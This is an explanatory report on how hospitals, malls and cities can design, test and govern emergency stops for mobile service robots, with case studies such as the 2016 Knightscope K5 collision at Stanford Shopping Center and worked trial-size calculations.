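The study also does not report asking a visitor or passer-by to stop a robot. That was a reasonable limit for one-day events with many other things to measure, but a working button helps only if people recognise it, believe they may press it and reach it in time. The escalator button at Davis station also worked, but riders walked past it. Suppose 70% of visitors recognise the robot's button, 80% of those believe they may press it, and 90% of those reach it in time (invented figures). Only about half of all visitors would then stop the robot, even if the button never failed.

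### An acceptance test with untrained people

A hospital can test the whole stopping process by staging a harmless problem. The robot drives along a quiet corridor at its normal speed, dragging a spare drip stand with no patient attached. The participants are visitors and staff with no robot training, including some wheelchair users. They have agreed to take part in a test involving robots but haven't been told about the stop button. A trained person follows with a wireless stop control and ends the trial if the participant hasn't stopped the robot within, say, 15 seconds.

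If someone did not press the button, the team then repeats the run and asks them to stop the robot. If they succeed this time, they may not have realised before that they were allowed to press it, and a clearer sign could help. If they still can't find or reach the button, they need a better-placed one. In *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025), one participant in a hands-on study called the emergency stop "poorly positioned", a problem that an engineer would not find by checking the circuit.

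The instructions given to participants greatly affect what a test can show. *Towards Cognitive Robots That People Accept in Their Home* (2022) describes a planned experiment in which participants learn beforehand to click a red stop button if they feel uneasy or expect the robot to fail. This can show when people think a robot should stop, but not whether an unprepared visitor would look for a button, so only each participant's first, unprompted run should count towards the hospital's result.

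The hospital should repeat the test under the conditions most likely to expose a weakness:

| Condition | What the team does | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Night shift | Runs the test with normal night staffing and lighting | Someone on the ward stops the robot, and a trained porter comes to restart it |
| Network cut | Disconnects the robot just before the supervisor orders a stop | The robot stops within its timeout, and its button still works |
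| Usual supervisor absent | Sends an alert and phones the number on the robot | A named stand-in answers both in time |

The network test can reveal a fault that never appears while the connection is good. Bu, Bremers and colleagues describe such a fault in *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024). In early tests, their robot went out of range just before a stop command arrived, and the motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received. They recommend putting a watchdog on the motor controller, where it can stop the wheels even if the software above it has lost contact.

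#### How many trials are enough

Suppose 60 people try to stop the robot and all succeed. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is:

(1 − p)^60

If the true failure rate is about 4.9%, the chance of 60 successes in 60 trials is 5%. At 95% confidence, that result therefore still allows a failure rate of nearly 5%, or one person in twenty. To bring the limit below 1%, the hospital would need 299 trials without a failure. A single failure in 60 trials raises the limit to about 7.7%.

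The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. The hospital would learn almost nothing about visitors from sixty presses by the same porter. It also can't apply the combined result to each condition. If only 15 of the 60 trials took place at night, 15 successes would still be consistent with a night-time failure rate of about 18%.

A perfect score is unlikely with people who have never heard of the button. If 48 of 60 stop the robot, the observed success rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 88%. The hospital should decide before the test what rate it will accept and what it will do if the result falls short, such as moving the buttons or slowing the robots down. It then has to test the change with new participants, because the first group now knows where the button is.

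## Hospitals

Most hospital robots carry things. The TUG, made by the American company Aethon, hauls meals, linen, medicines and waste, and can carry up to 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg), according to KQED's *UCSF's New Hospital Offers Robots and Other High-Tech Bells and Whistles*. Parkview Health's *Newest fleet of robots continue supporting safety and efficiency at PRMC* (2024) reports that TUGs at one Indiana hospital made 41,510 deliveries in 2023, about 114 a day. If staff there had to attend to a stopped robot on one delivery in 500 (an invented rate), they would do so about 83 times a year.

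Moxi, another American robot, has a torso, a head and a bendable arm, stands about 1.4 metres tall and weighs around 136 kg. Staff at MacNeal Hospital summon it from tablet kiosks, and it usually brings supplies within 10 minutes, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals*. Other robots scrub floors or disinfect rooms. Some that disinfect use ultraviolet light, which can injure eyes and skin, so their stop control has to turn off the lamps as well as stop the wheels.

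The people who watch the robots may work in the building or far away. At Froedtert Hospital in Milwaukee, a member of the cleaning team monitors five TUG robots on a workstation or tablet, according to Health Facilities Management's *Robots aid Froedtert Hospital's EVS team*. Aethon's *It's more than a delivery robot, and we provide much more* says that staff at the company's command centre monitor customers' robots around the clock and step in when necessary. The cleaner, unlike the command centre's staff, can walk to a robot and pull a sheet out of its wheels.

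Nurses and porters mostly meet the robots in passing, so they depend on short instructions. UNC Hospitals' *The TUG Robots Are Coming* (2018) tells staff to press the red button and move the robot aside in an emergency, and not to touch a TUG while it is moving. A nurse who remembers only the rule against touching might hesitate when a robot catches a drip line, so the instructions should say that staff may always press the red button, even when the robot is moving.

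### Who gets the call at Changi General Hospital

Changi General Hospital in Singapore has more than 80 robots, from several manufacturers. *New software enables different robots to communicate with each other* (Wong, 2022) reports that the hospital had to build dedicated lifts for its robots when it began using them in 2015. It now uses shared software called RoMi-H, which connects the robots to one another and to the building's lifts, doors and fire alarms. Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)* sets out the rules for connecting a robot, and these show much of what happens when one goes wrong.

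If a robot taking medicines to the emergency department stops on the way, someone at the dashboard can see where it is, because the robot normally sends its position and status to RoMi-H once a second. Every robot must accept pause and resume commands from RoMi-H. If the connection fails, the sender repeats its message until a set cut-off time, then alerts the system integrator, the company or team that connects the hospital's systems.

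Changi General Hospital has its own engineers to handle problems on the floor. Its *SIX Degrees of Innovation* profiles Azreena Zamree, who often visits the emergency department, helps to troubleshoot its robots and deals with their manufacturers. Nurses there have someone who understands both their work and the machines. The integration rules don't name anyone for a ward to phone at night, so a hospital that copies them should add a phone number and a night rota.

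Another weakness in the rules is that they require an emergency move that the minimum level of integration doesn't provide. At that level, RoMi-H can see a robot's destination and pause the robot, but can't redirect it. In a fire, an evacuation or a "Code Blue" (a medical emergency such as a cardiac arrest), however, the robot must move to a set area on RoMi-H's command. The manufacturer therefore has to provide this function separately, and the hospital should see it work before accepting the robot.

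RoMi-H must keep its messages for at least two weeks. A complaint or injury claim that needs investigating may arrive later than that, so staff should save a copy of the messages after any serious incident.

### The same robot on two kinds of ward

A robot can be welcome on one ward and a nuisance on another. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. They used ethnography, studying people in their ordinary work instead of setting up an experiment, to compare medical units with post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth.

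Staff on the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, and clutter in the corridors obstructed the robot. The post-partum units fitted the robot into their routine because, according to Boinot's summary of the study, *A robot as a co-worker?*, critical situations were rarer there and a maintenance worker was always on hand to load the linen. Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?* reports that one worker on the post-natal ward called the robot "my buddy", while oncology staff found it extremely annoying.

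The study is old, and newer robots should be better at steering around clutter, although no robot can steer through a corridor full of beds. The difference between the wards still matters because a busy ward is likely to have the most stops and the fewest staff free to deal with them. A trial on a quiet ward will therefore make the robot look easier to manage than it is. The hospital should include its busiest ward in the trial and count how often staff there have to leave a patient to deal with the robot.

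### What a stop can hold up

Changi gives a robot carrying life-saving medicine right of way over one carrying linen. This shortens the journey but doesn't help if the medicine robot itself stops, so the pharmacy needs a deadline for sending a person instead. Suppose a dose is due within 30 minutes, preparing a replacement takes 8 minutes and walking to the ward takes 6 (invented figures). The pharmacy has to start preparing the replacement within 16 minutes, so an alert sent only after the robot has had 20 minutes to free itself would arrive too late. The same calculation works for a blood sample on its way to the laboratory, except that replacing the sample means going back to the patient.

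The medicine may also be locked inside the stopped robot. The TUGs at UCSF's hospital in San Francisco check a person's fingerprint or other biometric before they release medicines. ST Engineering's *Transforming Hospital Operations with Autonomous Mobile Robots* describes a cabinet that records who opened it and when. These controls prevent theft and mix-ups, but a nurse needs the medicine even when the robot has stopped. An emergency stop should leave the lock working, and the charge nurse should have a mechanical key for when the battery is flat. A signed record of each use of the key would keep the medicines traceable.

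A robot that stops in a lift can hold up the whole building. Tampines Regional Library in Singapore has tested Open-RMF, open-source software that lets robots from different manufacturers share lifts, doors and corridors. RMF@TRL's *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* (2022) explains what its lift does when a robot needs it:

1. The lift takes the people already inside to their floors and cancels the calls of anyone waiting.
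2. It switches to robot mode, in which it ignores new button presses.
3. It carries the robot to its floor and stands there with the doors open until a new command arrives.
4. It returns to normal service when the robot's trip is over.

Changi's procedure is similar and returns the lift to passengers only after the robot has signalled that it is out. A robot that stops halfway through the doors can't send that signal, so staff moving a patient's bed could find that the call buttons don't work. The library's lift has a key switch that returns it to manual use. A hospital needs a similar switch and a key holder on every shift, as well as someone who can pull the robot clear of the doors.

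When a hospital suspends its fleet, staff also have to take over the robots' work. Zhu, Lew and colleagues report in *Smart Materials Delivery* that before Changi's operating theatres had robots, some loads weighed up to 200 kg and took two people to push. They put the nursing time the robots saved at 2.2 full-time posts. If managers have no plan for covering that work, they will be under pressure to restart the robots before anyone understands the fault.

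### A fire alarm, minute by minute

Hospitals often respond to a fire by moving patients, some of them in beds, through fire doors to a safer part of the same floor. A robot in the corridor could block a bed, and one in a doorway could keep a fire door from closing. The timeline below uses invented times to show how the alarm might unfold at the invented hospital with twelve robots.

| Time | Building and robots | People |
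|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The alarm panel signals the fleet server and the lifts | Nurses move patients away from the fire and close doors |
| 0:05 | The server cancels all deliveries and sends each robot to the nearest parking place | The supervisor opens the fleet screen |
| 0:30 | Ten robots have parked. A lift opens at the ground floor, and Robot 4 drives out | The ground-floor porter keeps people clear of Robot 4 |
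| 1:00 | Robot 4 has parked. Robot 7 is still outside Ward 3B | The supervisor phones 3B and says where Robot 7 is |
| 1:30 | Robot 7 has not moved | A nurse presses its red button, and she and a colleague push it out of the way |
| 3:00 | The screen shows eleven robots parked and Robot 7 stopped | The charge nurse confirms that the corridor is clear, and the supervisor tells the person in charge of the fire response |
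| All clear | The robots stay parked | A porter inspects Robot 7, and the supervisor restarts the others a few at a time |

The first step needs a dependable link between the alarm and the robots. Mobile Industrial Robots' *Ensure safe and automated emergency evacuations* describes a module that takes a fire alarm signal and orders a fleet to leave set zones. The module can connect by cable or Wi-Fi, but cable is better because a fire can disrupt the wireless network.

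#### Closed doors and lifts

To park within 30 seconds, a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second needs a parking place no more than 24 metres away. There should also be a parking place on each side of every fire door. UCSF's *Alarm Response & Building Evacuation* tells staff to contain fire and smoke by closing all doors leading into the fire area and around it. A robot whose parking place is beyond one of those doors would have to wait in front of it or open it again, and either could put people at risk.

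A robot in a lift needs separate instructions. When the alarm sounds, the library's lift immediately leaves robot mode, goes to the first floor and holds its doors open. Changi requires a robot in a lift to drive out and go to a set area. If a hospital's lifts behave like the library's, its robots need a map of the floor where they will exit and a parking place there, away from the firefighters' route. The robot should also store the instruction to leave, because it may have no network connection in the lift.

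#### When a robot stays put

In the library's simulated tests, robots driving along their normal routes went to a parking place when the alarm sounded, but one that was halfway through scanning a bookshelf did not. As of December 2022, someone had to cancel its task by hand before the software would send it away. A hospital robot could have the same problem while unloading a cart or cleaning a room. The server in the timeline therefore cancels every task at the start, and the hospital should test the alarm while robots are in the middle of each kind of job.

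The library's final tests also included five runs in which the alarm went off while a real robot was moving. Even if all five succeeded, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Updates can also change the result. ROS Index lists a correction to Open-RMF's emergency response in April 2023. The hospital should repeat the test after each update, for example during its regular fire drills.

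Staff therefore need to be ready to move a robot themselves, even where the robots normally clear the way. Mercy (2022), an American hospital group, reports that its TUGs respond to emergencies by leaving the area. UNC Hospitals, which uses robots from the same manufacturer, has designated places where they stop in an emergency, but it still tells staff to treat them as carts and make sure they aren't blocking exits, corridors or doorways. This instruction is safer because it works even when the network or the fleet server has failed.

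UNC also tells staff not to push a TUG into a stairwell or a closet. People may need the stairs to get out, and a porter may not find a robot left in a closet. If the robot's brakes have locked and nobody nearby can release them, the people moving patients should take another route at once and report the blockage.

If it is safe, someone on each floor should also check in person that each robot is in its bay, because a robot that has lost track of its position could appear in its bay on the supervisor's map while standing a metre outside it.

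After the alarm, people should decide when the robots return. The library's lift controller ignores requests from robots until someone restarts it by hand. Mobile Industrial Robots' module lets robots resume or recover interrupted missions after the evacuation. This is convenient, but a ward may have moved, and a robot that resumes its old delivery could take supplies to an empty room or drive into a corridor full of beds.

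#### Pull aside, freeze or leave?

Brian Gerkey argues in Robotics 24/7's *Open-RMF Addresses Growing Robotics Interoperability Needs* that robots should move to the sides of hallways during a fire. Changi sends them to set areas instead. An experiment suggests that people prefer robots to leave the corridor altogether when possible.

In *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) had 56 people escape from a virtual hotel after a fire alarm. Each participant walked down a corridor 30 metres long and 2.2 metres wide, where they met four robots. Half the participants had a plain corridor, and half had one with niches big enough for a robot. Everyone completed four trials, with the robots behaving differently in each, and then ranked the four behaviours from 1 (best) to 4.

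| Behaviour | What the robots did | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | Pulled into a niche, or over to the wall if there was none | 1.29 |
| Line escape | Drove along the sides of the corridor towards the exit | 2.25 |
| Freeze | Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Shortest path | Drove down the middle towards the exit | 3.55 |

When the robots hid, participants' closest distance to one averaged 1.66 metres with niches and 0.81 metres without. Participants felt slightly more delayed by the line escape when there were niches that the robots ignored, although their recorded movements were no different. The researchers suggest that people expect a robot to use an obvious space, but they did not measure those expectations directly.

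The participants were aged 18 to 34, and each escaped alone, without a crowd or a bed to push. The rankings show what people found comfortable, so a hospital can't use them to determine which behaviour would get the most patients out. Space is a stronger reason to use niches. A robot 0.4 metres wide against the wall of a 2.2-metre corridor leaves 1.8 metres, enough for one bed about a metre wide but not for two to pass each other.

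Freezing's low rank is also a reason not to respond to a fire with a remote emergency stop, which would freeze the whole fleet.

### Patients who cannot step aside

UNC asks people to step aside and let a TUG robot pass. Patients relearning to walk may not be able to, patients lying on trolleys can't, and sedated or confused patients may not notice the robot. None of them can be expected to reach a stop button, and a call bell or phone call is too slow to replace one.

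Near patients, safety has to depend more on the robot's route and speed. The hospital can send robots through back corridors, keep them off the ward during walking exercises and meal times, and have them wait for a clear corridor instead of squeezing past a wheelchair. A nurse who is helping a patient walk can pause the robot before it comes near, ideally with a wireless control, because she may not be able to let go of the patient.

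Patients in Changi's emergency department can stop the blanket robot themselves by touching its screen and choosing a blanket, according to Medical Channel Asia's *Robotic Assistants Transform Healthcare Delivery in Changi Hospital*. This is convenient for someone who can stand or lean over, but it would be a poor emergency control for a patient who can't reach the screen.

Children may run towards a robot. In 2016, KFF Health News found that young patients at a San Francisco children's hospital followed the TUG robots down the hall and liked to climb on and ride them. A scanner that detects people in the robot's path may miss a child on top of it, and a robot built to carry 450 kg may not register a child's weight. On a children's ward, the acceptance test should include a child-sized dummy on the robot, and staff should know that they can stop it immediately.

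### Where only a few people may touch the robot

In an isolation ward or an operating theatre, the nearest trained porter may not be allowed in without protective or sterile clothing, so the hospital should train someone who already works inside to inspect and restart the robot. It should also tell everyone that infection rules never forbid pressing the red button in an emergency. Staff can clean the button and change their gloves afterwards, so its surface must withstand disinfectant.

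An outbreak makes this more pressing, because the hospital wants robots to do more while fewer people enter the wards. *Outbreak Preparedness* reports that a trial at Singapore's National Centre for Infectious Diseases started from 13 deliveries a day across seven wards, and that its planners estimated an outbreak would require 105 a day across 14 wards. If one delivery in 50 needed a person's help (an invented rate), someone would have to help a robot about once every four days normally and twice a day during an outbreak. If a person coming from outside also had to spend 5 minutes putting on protective clothing, most of the intervention time could pass before they reached the door.

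A robot that has been in an isolation room shouldn't go to the ordinary repair area until someone has disinfected it. A robot taken out of service there therefore needs a parking place inside the isolation zone and a sign showing whether it is clean.

### Protecting the fleet's control server

An intruder who took control of a server that can send twelve robots to parking places during a fire could use it to send them into doorways. The security company Cynerio found serious flaws in the systems that control TUG robots, including some that let an outsider reach fleet functions without a password, according to the blog Failure First. A hospital should ask the manufacturer to confirm in writing that the hospital's version includes fixes for known flaws, and should keep the server off the networks that patients and visitors use.

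The security team also needs to know which robots would stop, and where, if it disconnected the server during an attack. It should warn the wards before disconnecting it, unless the robots are already putting people in danger. The red buttons have to work without the server, since they may be the only stop control the hospital can still trust.

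## Malls, pavements and other public places

A hospital can train its nurses and put a porter on every shift, but most people near a robot in a mall or on a pavement have never encountered it before, don't know who runs it and will soon leave. The nearest person who can inspect and restart it may be a guard at the far end of the building or a technician across town.

Several organisations also share the responsibility. One company may own a mall, another may rent the shop whose doorway the robot is blocking, and a third may operate the robot. The shopkeeper has no contract with the operator, so she can complain but can't require anyone to move the robot. The mall could solve this by giving every tenant the supervisor's phone number and the right to have a robot moved away from the shop front.

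Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company, owns the security robots it leases out, and its analysts watch the cameras for some customers. Donaldson reports in *Knightscope K5 robot* that a customer can use a web browser to order a robot to park. The customer can therefore end a patrol remotely, but a shopper standing beside the robot can't end it.

### The toddler at Stanford Shopping Center

Stanford Shopping Center, a Californian mall owned by Simon Property Group, began testing two Knightscope robots in May 2015, according to Mountain View Voice's *Robots deployed to protect and serve* (2015). The mall collision that Perez cites happened there on 7 July 2016, between a 16-month-old boy and a K5, a model about 1.5 metres tall and weighing 136 kg. The boy was left with a scraped leg and a swollen foot.

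The boy's mother, Tiffany Teng, said that the robot knocked him face down and rolled over his right foot. She screamed and pushed against it without success, and her husband had to pull the boy away, according to Mercury News' *Stanford Shopping Center* (2016). Knightscope, however, said in a statement reproduced in Crowe's *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (2016) that the robot veered left to avoid the boy, he ran backwards into its front corner, the robot stopped, and he fell.

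Knightscope based its version on the robot's video and sensor data. In KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, Stacy Stephens, a Knightscope vice president, argued that running over someone would have produced a vibration alert or a motor fault, and the robot had recorded neither. But the company also says that the boy ran into the robot, and the sensors recorded no vibration from that collision either. They could also have missed the wheel touching his foot, so the lack of an alert is weak evidence that it didn't. The video is better evidence, though Teng said the cameras may not have captured everything.

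Teng also said a mall guard had told her that a robot had hit another child that week. Knightscope said it had heard of no similar incident. Both statements could be true if the guard's report never reached the company, which is plausible when one organisation employs the guards and another monitors the robots.

According to Knightscope, the robot resumed its patrol once the parents had picked up the boy and the path was clear. Robots often end a protective stop this way, but it is the wrong response to a collision with a child. No sensor had registered the contact, so the software could not distinguish the collision from an ordinary stop for an obstacle.

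A stop button might not have spared him the injury. The K5 typically moved at about 1 mile per hour, so it would have travelled about 90 centimetres if a parent had taken two seconds to press the button. That would have been too late to prevent the fall and perhaps too late to protect his foot. But the robot would have stayed in place until somebody reset it, giving a guard time to examine it and save the video.

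The robots at the mall had a button on top that opened a two-way call to a security centre. Knightscope's data sheet for a later K5 lists an intercom button but no emergency stop, although sales material might leave one out. That model weighs 190 kg and can reach 3 miles per hour. At that speed, it has about 12 times the kinetic energy of the 2016 robot at its usual pace, so the boy's minor injuries don't show how badly the newer robot could hurt someone.

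#### Who stopped the patrols

Stephens told Archer News that Knightscope shut the machines down "the moment we heard about it", but he did not say when that was (*Will robocops return to patrol at shopping center after incident?*). On 12 July, five days after the collision, the mall announced that the robots would stay docked until the investigation ended.

It was less clear who could bring them back. Stephens said the patrols were the mall's responsibility, and a representative of the mall said its management would reply "at the appropriate time". Mountain View Voice's *Knightscope upgrades tot-injuring bot* (2016) reported that by 5 August the company had upgraded the robot. Before a robot returns, someone still has to check that an upgrade fixes the problem. The mall and Knightscope should have agreed in advance who would check this and what evidence they would need.

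Knightscope pointed to more than 35,000 hours of operation without a reported incident. Suppose a mall runs two robots for 12 hours a day (invented figures), or a combined 8,760 hours a year. At one injury per 35,000 hours, it would expect an injury about every four years. But that rate rests on a single event, so the data are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with slightly more than one injury a year. The mall would need evidence about the specific fault before restarting the robots.

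### A button that calls for help

In June 2019, the police in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, put a K5 robot marked "POLICE" on patrol in a public park. When a fight broke out there later that year, Cogo Guebara ran to the robot and pressed its emergency alert button. NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports that the robot told her to step out of the way. "It just kept ringing and ringing," she said. The robot continued along its route, and a man with her called 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended, an ambulance took away a woman who was bleeding from the head.

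The button called Knightscope because the police had not yet connected it to their department. The police chief said this was why they were not advertising the feature. But people would expect a button on a robot marked "POLICE" to call the police, and there was no sign in the park to correct this expectation. Guebara said nobody answered, so sending the calls to the police would have solved the problem only if someone there picked up.

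Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (February 2020) stated that the button now reached police dispatchers immediately. The post also reproduces a police analysis that described the robot as "operating at full capacity" from June to December 2019, a period that includes when the police chief told NBC News that the button was not connected to his department. Customers should therefore press the button to check who answers, rather than rely on the paperwork.

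If the robot itself had been the danger, for instance by pinning a child against a wall, pressing the alert button would have been no more use. People in a hurry need to be able to tell the two kinds of button apart:

| | Call button | Stop button |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Opens a line to a person | Stops the robot's movement |
| When to press it | A fight, a fall, a lost child | The robot is hurting or trapping someone, or is about to |
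| What it relies on | A network, the right number and someone to answer | The robot's own safety system |
| How the person knows it worked | Somebody speaks | The robot stops and shows that it will stay stopped |
| Marking | Blue, with a telephone symbol and the name of whoever answers | Red on yellow, with the word "STOP" |
| How to test it | Press it at the busiest hour and at night, and time the answer | Press it while the robot is driving, and measure how far it travels |

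The call button should also pause the robot, so that the caller doesn't have to walk alongside it while talking. The emergency stop button should also alert the supervisor, who can then speak through the robot's loudspeaker to the person who pressed it.

One visitor to the park, Violeta Alvaraz, wanted to know who was guiding the robot, whether she would get into trouble for touching it, and whether she should still call 911. A short label could answer all three questions: "Anyone may press red to stop this robot. Press blue to talk to Park Security, who run it. In an emergency, call 911."

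Security companies have a commercial reason to explain less about their robots. Stephens confirmed to NBC News that the robots deter crime partly because people don't know what they can do. A thief who can't tell what the cameras detect may well go elsewhere. This gives companies a reason to keep quiet about the sensors but not about the stop button, since a thief can already halt most robots by standing in front of them.

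### Children who gang up on a robot

Any stop button that a shopper can reach will also attract children. Their interest in a robot can turn into abuse, as Dražen Brščić and colleagues saw when they sent a humanoid called Robovie 2 around a shopping complex in Osaka. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, the robot was under remote control. It asked anyone in its way to step aside and turned back if they refused. Groups of unsupervised children blocked it on purpose, and some punched, kicked and shook it. A couple of times, a child hit the robot on the head with a bottle.

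The researchers used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse was likely, and tested escape strategies in a computer simulation of pedestrians. The resulting method works in three steps:

1. The robot checks whether the people near it are taller or shorter than 1.4 metres, which serves as a rough test for children.
2. It estimates the risk of abuse from their heights, how long the encounter has lasted and how crowded the area is.
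3. If the risk is high, it heads for a busier area or a taller person, so that an adult is close enough to step in.

The method reduced abuse when the researchers tried it in the real mall. In a related 13-day study, researchers interviewed 23 children who had seriously abused the robot. 74% described it as human-like, and half thought their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. The sample is small and includes only children who had misbehaved, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. But the children's answers suggest that a sign asking them to be kind to the robot would have little effect on this group.

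An emergency stop would defeat this escape method, because a child who presses the button keeps the robot in the middle of the group until somebody comes to reset it. Moving the button higher would exclude many wheelchair users, and a child 1.4 metres tall could still press it because they can reach well above their own head.

Adults may not behave much better than children. Nishiwaki et al. (2024) note that children committed most of the abuse of robots in some studies, while other researchers also saw it from adults. *Too good to be true* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small humanoid robot offered people free cookies. Nine people touched the robot uninvited, and eight of them repeatedly pressed its power button. The robot said "Do not touch me" when people touched it. Two people quickly walked away after it objected to touching or stealing, but most of the others were amused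 and touched it more, until the experimenters had to intervene.

A robot's response to its stop button should therefore be dull. It could give the same short message every time, such as "Stopped. Staff are on their way", without pleading or funny noises. A supervisor who sees on camera that children are playing can speak to them or send a guard. After three needless presses in ten minutes, the guard who resets the robot could send it to its parking place for an hour.

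The mall also has to decide how often it will let children stop the robot. If they press the button 15 times a day and a guard spends 4 minutes on each press (invented figures), that takes an hour of the guard's time every day. If that is too much, the mall should keep the robot away from the play area after school. Removing the button would save the same hour, but parents would then have no way to stop the robot.

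### People who help, make way or get in the way

Most encounters with robots in public are much less dramatic. In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) followed two models of cleaning robot at a large European airport and recorded six hours of video. They analysed 40 moments, each 10 seconds to 3 minutes long, and examined 22 shorter clips in more detail. Because they chose moments that seemed noteworthy, the study shows what kinds of trouble occur but not how often.

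In one clip, a robot is sweeping around a closed gate when a plane arrives. As the passengers come out, the robot gets stuck behind a luggage trolley in their path. It doesn't hit anyone, but an emergency stop would have left it in their way. The cleaning supervisor has to drive it away by hand. The cleaners already prefer to run the robots at night, when the gates are quieter. Connecting the robots to the arrivals timetable would be another way to avoid the problem.

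Even a cautious stop can confuse people. In another clip, a robot halts in front of two pairs of passengers, who stop too because they can't tell whether it is letting them pass. After a few seconds they walk around it. The robot then sets off into the path of a mother and child, and the mother has to pull the child along to get past in time. Brown and colleagues call this the "halting problem", a term from earlier research on self-driving cars.

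People near a stopped robot need to know whether it will stay still. A steady red light could mean that it won't move until staff arrive, while a flashing white light and a two-second delay could warn that it is about to move.

People often help robots too. Brown and colleagues cite observations of passers-by in Tallinn who freed delivery robots from snow, and Yu and colleagues cite pedestrians who removed obstacles and workers who paused to let a robot through. In Yu and colleagues' own field study, however, most people ignored a robot that seemed to be stuck. These findings are compatible, because reports of people helping focus on those who stopped, while Yu and colleagues also saw everyone who walked past.

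Asking for help more directly might not work much better, since people in an earlier laboratory study by Yu and colleagues found it impolite when a robot asked aloud. A fleet operator should not rely on unpaid passers-by, just as Waymo should not rely on San Francisco's emergency staff, but the labels on its robots should tell people what help is safe. Lifting a branch out of the way is fine, but nobody should try to push a 190 kg robot off a kerb alone.

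### When the robot has already stopped in the way

On a pavement, a stationary robot can be as dangerous as a moving one, especially to someone who can't step off the kerb to get round it. Suppose a wheelchair user is crossing a road at 1 metre per second, and a delivery robot is waiting in the middle of the dropped kerb on the far side. The ramp is 1.2 metres wide and the robot 40 centimetres, which leaves 40 centimetres on each side, but her chair needs about 75. When she notices the robot, she is 5 metres from the kerb and the traffic will start moving in 8 seconds. These figures are invented, except for the robot's width, which is typical.

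She reaches the ramp with 3 seconds left, far too little time to phone anyone. Pressing the red button wouldn't help either, because the robot is already stationary and an emergency stop might lock its wheels. If a passer-by can't push it aside, she has to turn back into the road.

The fleet operator has to prevent this situation, because nobody can reliably rescue her from it. The robot should wait well back from the ramp and start crossing only when the ramp on the far side is clear. If someone approaches while the robot is on a ramp, it should leave the ramp without asking a supervisor. During an ordinary wait on level ground, its wheels should give way to a firm push so that a passer-by can move it.

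A mobility scooter poses a different problem because it may be moving faster than the robot. A rider travelling at 1.8 metres per second who takes a second to react covers 1.8 metres before braking, and so will hit a robot that cuts in 1.5 metres ahead and stops abruptly (these figures are also invented). The robot's log might show a correct protective stop, and the fleet operator could wrongly conclude that the rider was at fault. The robot needs to leave enough room ahead of people who are overtaking or following it, even when it has detected no obstacle in its own path.

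A stop button is also harder to reach on a small robot. Yu and colleagues built their robot about 60 centimetres high to match typical delivery robots, so a button on its lid would be too low for many people who can't bend. Delivery robots often carry a flag on a pole for visibility. A sturdier pole could hold a second button at about 90 centimetres, within reach of someone standing or sitting beside the robot.

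After a complaint, the operator should save the video, tell the person what it found and apply any correction to every robot that uses that ramp. A city that issues permits for delivery robots can require these steps as a condition of the permit.

### Suspending robots on a campus or across a city

In October 2023, a bomb hoax led to the suspension of Starship's delivery robots at Oregon State University. A bomb threat changes some of the usual advice about stopping a fleet, because sending every robot back to its base could bring a bomb to the staff there, and freezing the robots could leave one beside a crowded entrance. Customers will also want to open the robots to get their food.

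A campus could prepare for such a threat by agreeing on a sequence of steps with the police and the fleet operator. The university would first tell everyone to stay away from the robots and leave the lids closed. The operator would lock the lids remotely, stop new orders and give the police a map of every robot's position. The police would then decide whether any robot should move to open ground, because the operator does not understand the threat.

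Lifting the suspension takes longer. If one team needs 4 minutes to inspect each of 25 robots (invented figures), the inspections take 100 minutes, plus the time spent walking between robots. All the robots should stay out of service until the team has inspected the last one, because students couldn't tell a cleared robot from one still awaiting inspection.

A city can end a service more simply when it is the customer. Dublin, Ohio, planned a two-year trial of a Knightscope robot in a downtown park but ended it after less than ten months, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution Is Short Circuiting*. A spokeswoman said that the robot "did not fully meet our operational needs". This complaint was about usefulness, but the city could also have ended the trial over a safety problem. Huntington Park, by contrast, signed up for a sixth year, Donaldson reports.

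When private companies run the robots, the city usually can't stop them by cancelling a contract. It needs a legal power to restrict them, such as the power to suspend a permit, and an order precise enough for the companies to follow. An order to halt "immediately" could cause harm if a company obeyed it by freezing every robot on the spot, since one might be on a railway crossing, as the robot in Miami was.

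A better order would require companies to stop accepting new deliveries immediately and clear the pavements within a set time. A robot 1.5 kilometres from its depot needs about 21 minutes to return at 1.2 metres per second. As an illustration, a city could allow 30 minutes for robots to drive back and another hour for staff to collect any that can't. If the robots' driving is the problem, they should drive only to the nearest safe parking place and wait for a van.

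The order should also state the conditions for lifting it, such as a corrected map, a supervised trial on the affected streets and an inspector's approval. The city needs a list of every robot that was on the street when the order took effect, so that an inspector can check that the companies have brought them all in.
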